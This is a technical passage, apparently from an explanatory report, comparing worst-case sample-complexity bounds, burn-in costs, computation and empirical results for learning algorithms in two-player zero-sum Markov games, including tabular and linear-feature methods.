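At ε = 1, Nash-VI's bound is 8.1 × 10⁹ episodes, slightly more than V-learning's 6.4 × 10⁹. The leading term of Nash-VI's bound is 80 times smaller than V-learning's bound, but its second term is 100 times larger than its leading term. Nash-VI's bound is smaller than V-learning's when ε is below about 0.8, and at ε = 0.1 it is seven times smaller.

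Because of the factor 1 + S·ε, Nash-VI's first term is larger than its second only when ε is below 1/S, which is 0.01 here, or 0.05% of the reward range. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the second term also has one more logarithmic factor ι than the first, which lowers the threshold to 1/(S·ι). For this game ι is about 37, so the threshold is about 0.0003.

VI-Zero's bound has the same second term as Nash-VI's, so exploring without rewards raises the bound by only about 20% at ε = 1.

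With a simulator, the plug-in method needs 1.6 × 10⁹ samples at ε = 1, the number collected in 8 × 10⁷ episodes. This is a hundredth of Nash-VI's full bound, because the plug-in bound has no second term. Here, having a simulator matters more than the choice between the two best self-play methods.

### What a burn-in means

Nash-VI's burn-in is S³ABH⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹³ samples, and ME-Nash-QL's is SABH¹⁰ = 1.0 × 10¹⁷. ME-Nash-QL's is smaller only if S exceeds H³, which is 8,000 for this game. With 100 states, Nash-VI's burn-in is about 6,000 times smaller, although *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* describes it as generally much larger than ME-Nash-QL's.

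The burn-in is the number of samples at which the bound's two terms are equal, which corresponds to ε = 1/S for Nash-VI and ε = 1/H³ for ME-Nash-QL. The guarantee also holds with fewer samples. At ε = 1, for example, Nash-VI's whole bound is 1.6 × 10¹¹ samples, a hundredth of its burn-in. Below the burn-in, the error bound falls like 1/T instead of the leading term's 1/√T, but from a much higher starting level.

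The two methods' bounds have the same leading term, and their second terms are in the ratio S to H³. So whether S > H³ also determines which method has the smaller total bound, at any accuracy.

### Computation and memory

For this game, Nash-VI solves 2,000 linear programs before each episode. That is 1.6 × 10¹³ programs over 8.1 × 10⁹ episodes, which would take about 50 years at 10,000 per second. A practical implementation would plan less often, but the theorem covers the version that plans before every episode. ME-Nash-QL solves at most one program per step, and V-learning solves none. At ε = 1, where the sample bounds of V-learning and Nash-VI are close, the difference in computation strongly favors V-learning.

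Nash-VI stores about 20 million transition counts. ME-Nash-QL stores a small multiple of 200,000 numbers, and monotonic V-learning a small multiple of 40,000. Plain V-learning would also have to store its past policies, so monotonic V-learning is the sensible choice.

### Guarantees are not forecasts

These figures are all upper bounds for the worst possible game of a given size. A particular game may need far fewer episodes if its transitions are nearly deterministic or its equilibrium play stays in a few states.

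The dropped constants can also make the true guarantee much weaker. Yueh and colleagues state theirs explicitly in the regret bound for their posterior sampling method. Without constants and logarithms, the bound brings the average regret per episode down to 1 after H³S²AB = 8 × 10⁹ episodes, the same as Nash-VI's second term. With the constant of 37 and the logarithm, this takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes, some 60,000 times more.

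The bonus in Nash-VI is similarly conservative. It includes a term of order H²Sι/t, where t is the number of visits to an entry. In the example, even with a constant of 1, this term alone exceeds the largest possible total reward until the entry has had about 74,000 visits, and there are 200,000 entries. Until then, the entry's upper and lower estimates stay at their starting values. Getting useful estimates sooner requires a smaller bonus, which gives up the guarantee.

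The formulas are more reliable for comparing budgets than for setting one. Halving ε quadruples the leading terms, and doubling H multiplies Nash-VI's leading term by 8 and V-learning's by 32. If training stops early or uses a smaller bonus, one can measure the duality gap of the resulting policies directly.

### What experiments show

Littman's soccer experiment compared two learning rules on one game. Bab and Brafman's broader early study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* (2008), tested minimax Q-learning, R-max and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"). WoLF runs ordinary Q-learning over the player's own actions and gradually shifts its mixed policy towards the action that looks best. It shifts quickly when the player is doing worse than its average past policy would, and slowly when the player is doing better.

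Bab and Brafman used three grid games, each with 1,050 to 1,200 table entries, and ran each pairing for four million rounds. In the two wall games, an attacker tries to reach the right-hand column past a defender. In the tag game, a catcher chases an escaper and moves have random outcomes. The table shows the attacker's or catcher's average reward per round when each algorithm played against a copy of itself.

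| Game | Minimax average | Minimax Q-learning | WoLF | R-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 wall | 21.36 | within 0.5 after 1 million rounds, then very slow | reached it within 1.5 million rounds, then oscillated around it | reached it within 1 million rounds |
| 5 × 2 wall | 105.18 | settled on a suboptimal policy | came close exceptionally fast | reached it |
| 2 × 4 tag | 18.22 | close within 600,000 rounds | close within 600,000 rounds | within 0.2 |

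The R-max results for the wall games are for the version that treats an entry as known after 50 visits.

Bab and Brafman designed the 5 × 2 game to mislead random exploration. The attacker's reward for getting through rises from 100 in the top row to 200 in the bottom row, but the smaller rewards in the upper rows are easier to find first. When both players are in the middle row, the optimal move for both is down. After four million rounds of minimax Q-learning, the attacker moved up with probability 0.65 and the defender with probability 0.90. Bab and Brafman note that starting every estimate at 0 may have contributed, since it makes untried actions look unattractive. R-max, which starts from optimistic estimates, avoided this mistake.

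R-max also learned an optimal policy in the 3 × 3 game with about 840 of the 1,200 entries known. The rest did not matter to equilibrium play, which is one reason worst-case bounds can overstate the number of samples needed. A million rounds is about 830 per entry, whereas the Nash-VI budget in the worked example is 800,000 samples per entry. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the wall game has deterministic moves and one table for all steps.

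Playing against a different algorithm changed the results. In the 3 × 3 game, a minimax Q-learning attacker facing R-max improved at first, while R-max was still exploring. The attacker's average then fell to about 17, close to the 16.25 that random play earns, and barely recovered. By then the attacker rarely explored, and its learning rate was too low to correct what it had learned from R-max's early mistakes. In the 5 × 2 game, the same pairing left R-max with at most 88 of the 1,125 entries known, because the minimax Q-learner kept returning to the same few rows.

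WoLF usually earned more than the minimax value against R-max until R-max converged, adapting to each new R-max policy before the next one replaced it. The exception was a version of the 5 × 2 game without the extra rewards in the second and third rows, where WoLF earned less than the minimax value as attacker until convergence. Bab and Brafman recommend WoLF for competitive settings but found that it can settle on a best response to R-max that is not an equilibrium policy, a weakness that average reward does not reveal.

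Experiments with the newer algorithms are scarce. No published study appears to run Nash-VI, V-learning and ME-Nash-QL on the same game, so there is no evidence that their ranking in the budget table holds in practice. Yueh and colleagues' predator–prey experiment did not include the optimistic methods.

The clearest recent numbers are for matrix games, which have one state and one step. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compares Nash-TS, a posterior sampling method, with two other methods on six games. One game has a pure equilibrium, one has a fully mixed equilibrium, one has an equilibrium that mixes only some actions, and one has several equilibria. The other two have 25 and 50 actions per player, with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1. The players see only noisy payoffs, with a standard deviation of 1/5. Nash-TS finished with the smallest average cumulative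 duality gap in all six games. In the two games with mixed equilibria, the gap also grew at close to the rate predicted by the paper's asymptotic formula, so the formula gives a usable forecast for those games. The formula is specific to each game and is not a worst-case bound over all games of the same size.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on Nash-VI and Nash Q-learning in experiments on two-player video games. It scores policies by exploitability, which is how far the payoff a policy guarantees falls short of the value of the game. These games are symmetric, so their value is 0, and any challenger that wins on average shows that the policy is exploitable. In other games, the tester may not know the value needed to judge the challenger's result.

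### State spaces too large for a table

Every tabular bound grows at least in proportion to S, because a tabular method can't use data from one state to learn about another. Linear methods assume that d known features describe the game and connect its states, so d replaces the numbers of states and actions in the bound.

OMNI-VI, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, assumes a linear game. Each state and pair of actions has a known list of d numbers φ₁, …, φ_d, and the transition probabilities are

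P(s′ | s, a, b) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a, b)·μᵢ(s′)

The functions μᵢ are unknown and can differ at each step. Expected rewards are also linear in the features. A linear mixture game instead has the structure that VMG assumes, with d known functions φᵢ(s′ | s, a, b) and unknown weights θᵢ at each step:

P(s′ | s, a, b) = Σᵢ θᵢ·φᵢ(s′ | s, a, b)

The random version of the running example is a linear mixture game with d = 2. One known function sends each action pair to its usual state and the other sends it to the opposite state, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Every transition at step 1 gives information about the same two weights, whichever actions the players choose, while a tabular method would have to estimate four separate probabilities.

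Chen, Zhou and Gu point out that neither class of game contains the other. Their algorithm for linear mixture games, Nash-UCRL, has Nash regret of order d·H·√T, and they prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. They argue that the lower bound also holds for linear games, where OMNI-VI's regret of √(d³H³T) exceeds it by a factor of √(d·H). Dividing by the number of episodes gives the sample complexity:

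| Algorithm | Nash regret | Episodes | Episodes for d = 10, H = 20, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-VI, linear games | √(d³H³T) | d³H⁴/ε² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Nash-UCRL, linear mixture games | d·H·√T | d²H³/ε² | 8 × 10⁵ |

These figures do not depend on the number of states. VMG's bound is of the same order as Nash-UCRL's.

Like Nash-VI, Nash-UCRL keeps upper and lower estimates and computes a CCE, but it estimates the weights by regression instead of keeping a table of counts. It runs a second regression on squared values to estimate each observation's variance, and gives noisy observations less influence, which serves the same purpose as the Bernstein bonus.

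The saving depends entirely on d, the number of features. To cover every game of the 100-state example's size, OMNI-VI needs 10,000 features and Nash-UCRL needs a million. Their bounds are then about 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁶ episodes, compared with 8.1 × 10⁹ for Nash-VI. At ε = 1, Nash-UCRL has a smaller bound than Nash-VI only if about 1,000 features or fewer describe the game exactly.

These theorems make the strong assumptions that the features are given in advance and that the game fits them exactly. Chen, Zhou and Gu also assume that the learner knows the rewards, that the weights are bounded, and that one controller chooses both players' actions. The theorems do not cover a neural network that learns its own features.

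An algorithm can require a lot of computation even when the number of samples it needs does not depend on S. To evaluate a pair of actions, Nash-UCRL sums the features over all next states, weighted by their estimated values, and each of those values requires a CCE. Unless the features have special structure that shortens the sum, the computation grows with S. OMNI-VI needs values only for the next states in its data, but it recomputes a CCE for each of them in every episode, so planning gets slower as the data accumulate.

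Both algorithms use features of the joint action, so d tends to grow with A·B. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) instead uses features of the state and each player's own action. The transition probabilities, averaged over the other players' actions, must be linear in these features for any policies those players use. A tabular game then needs only d = S·max(A, B), or 1,000 instead of 10,000 in the example.

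Gai and Shi study a harder problem, in which the policies must also withstand a limited shift in the transition probabilities. With a simulator, their method finds an approximate CCE in H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, which is about 5 × 10¹⁴ for d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by sixteen, compared with four for methods that scale as 1/ε².
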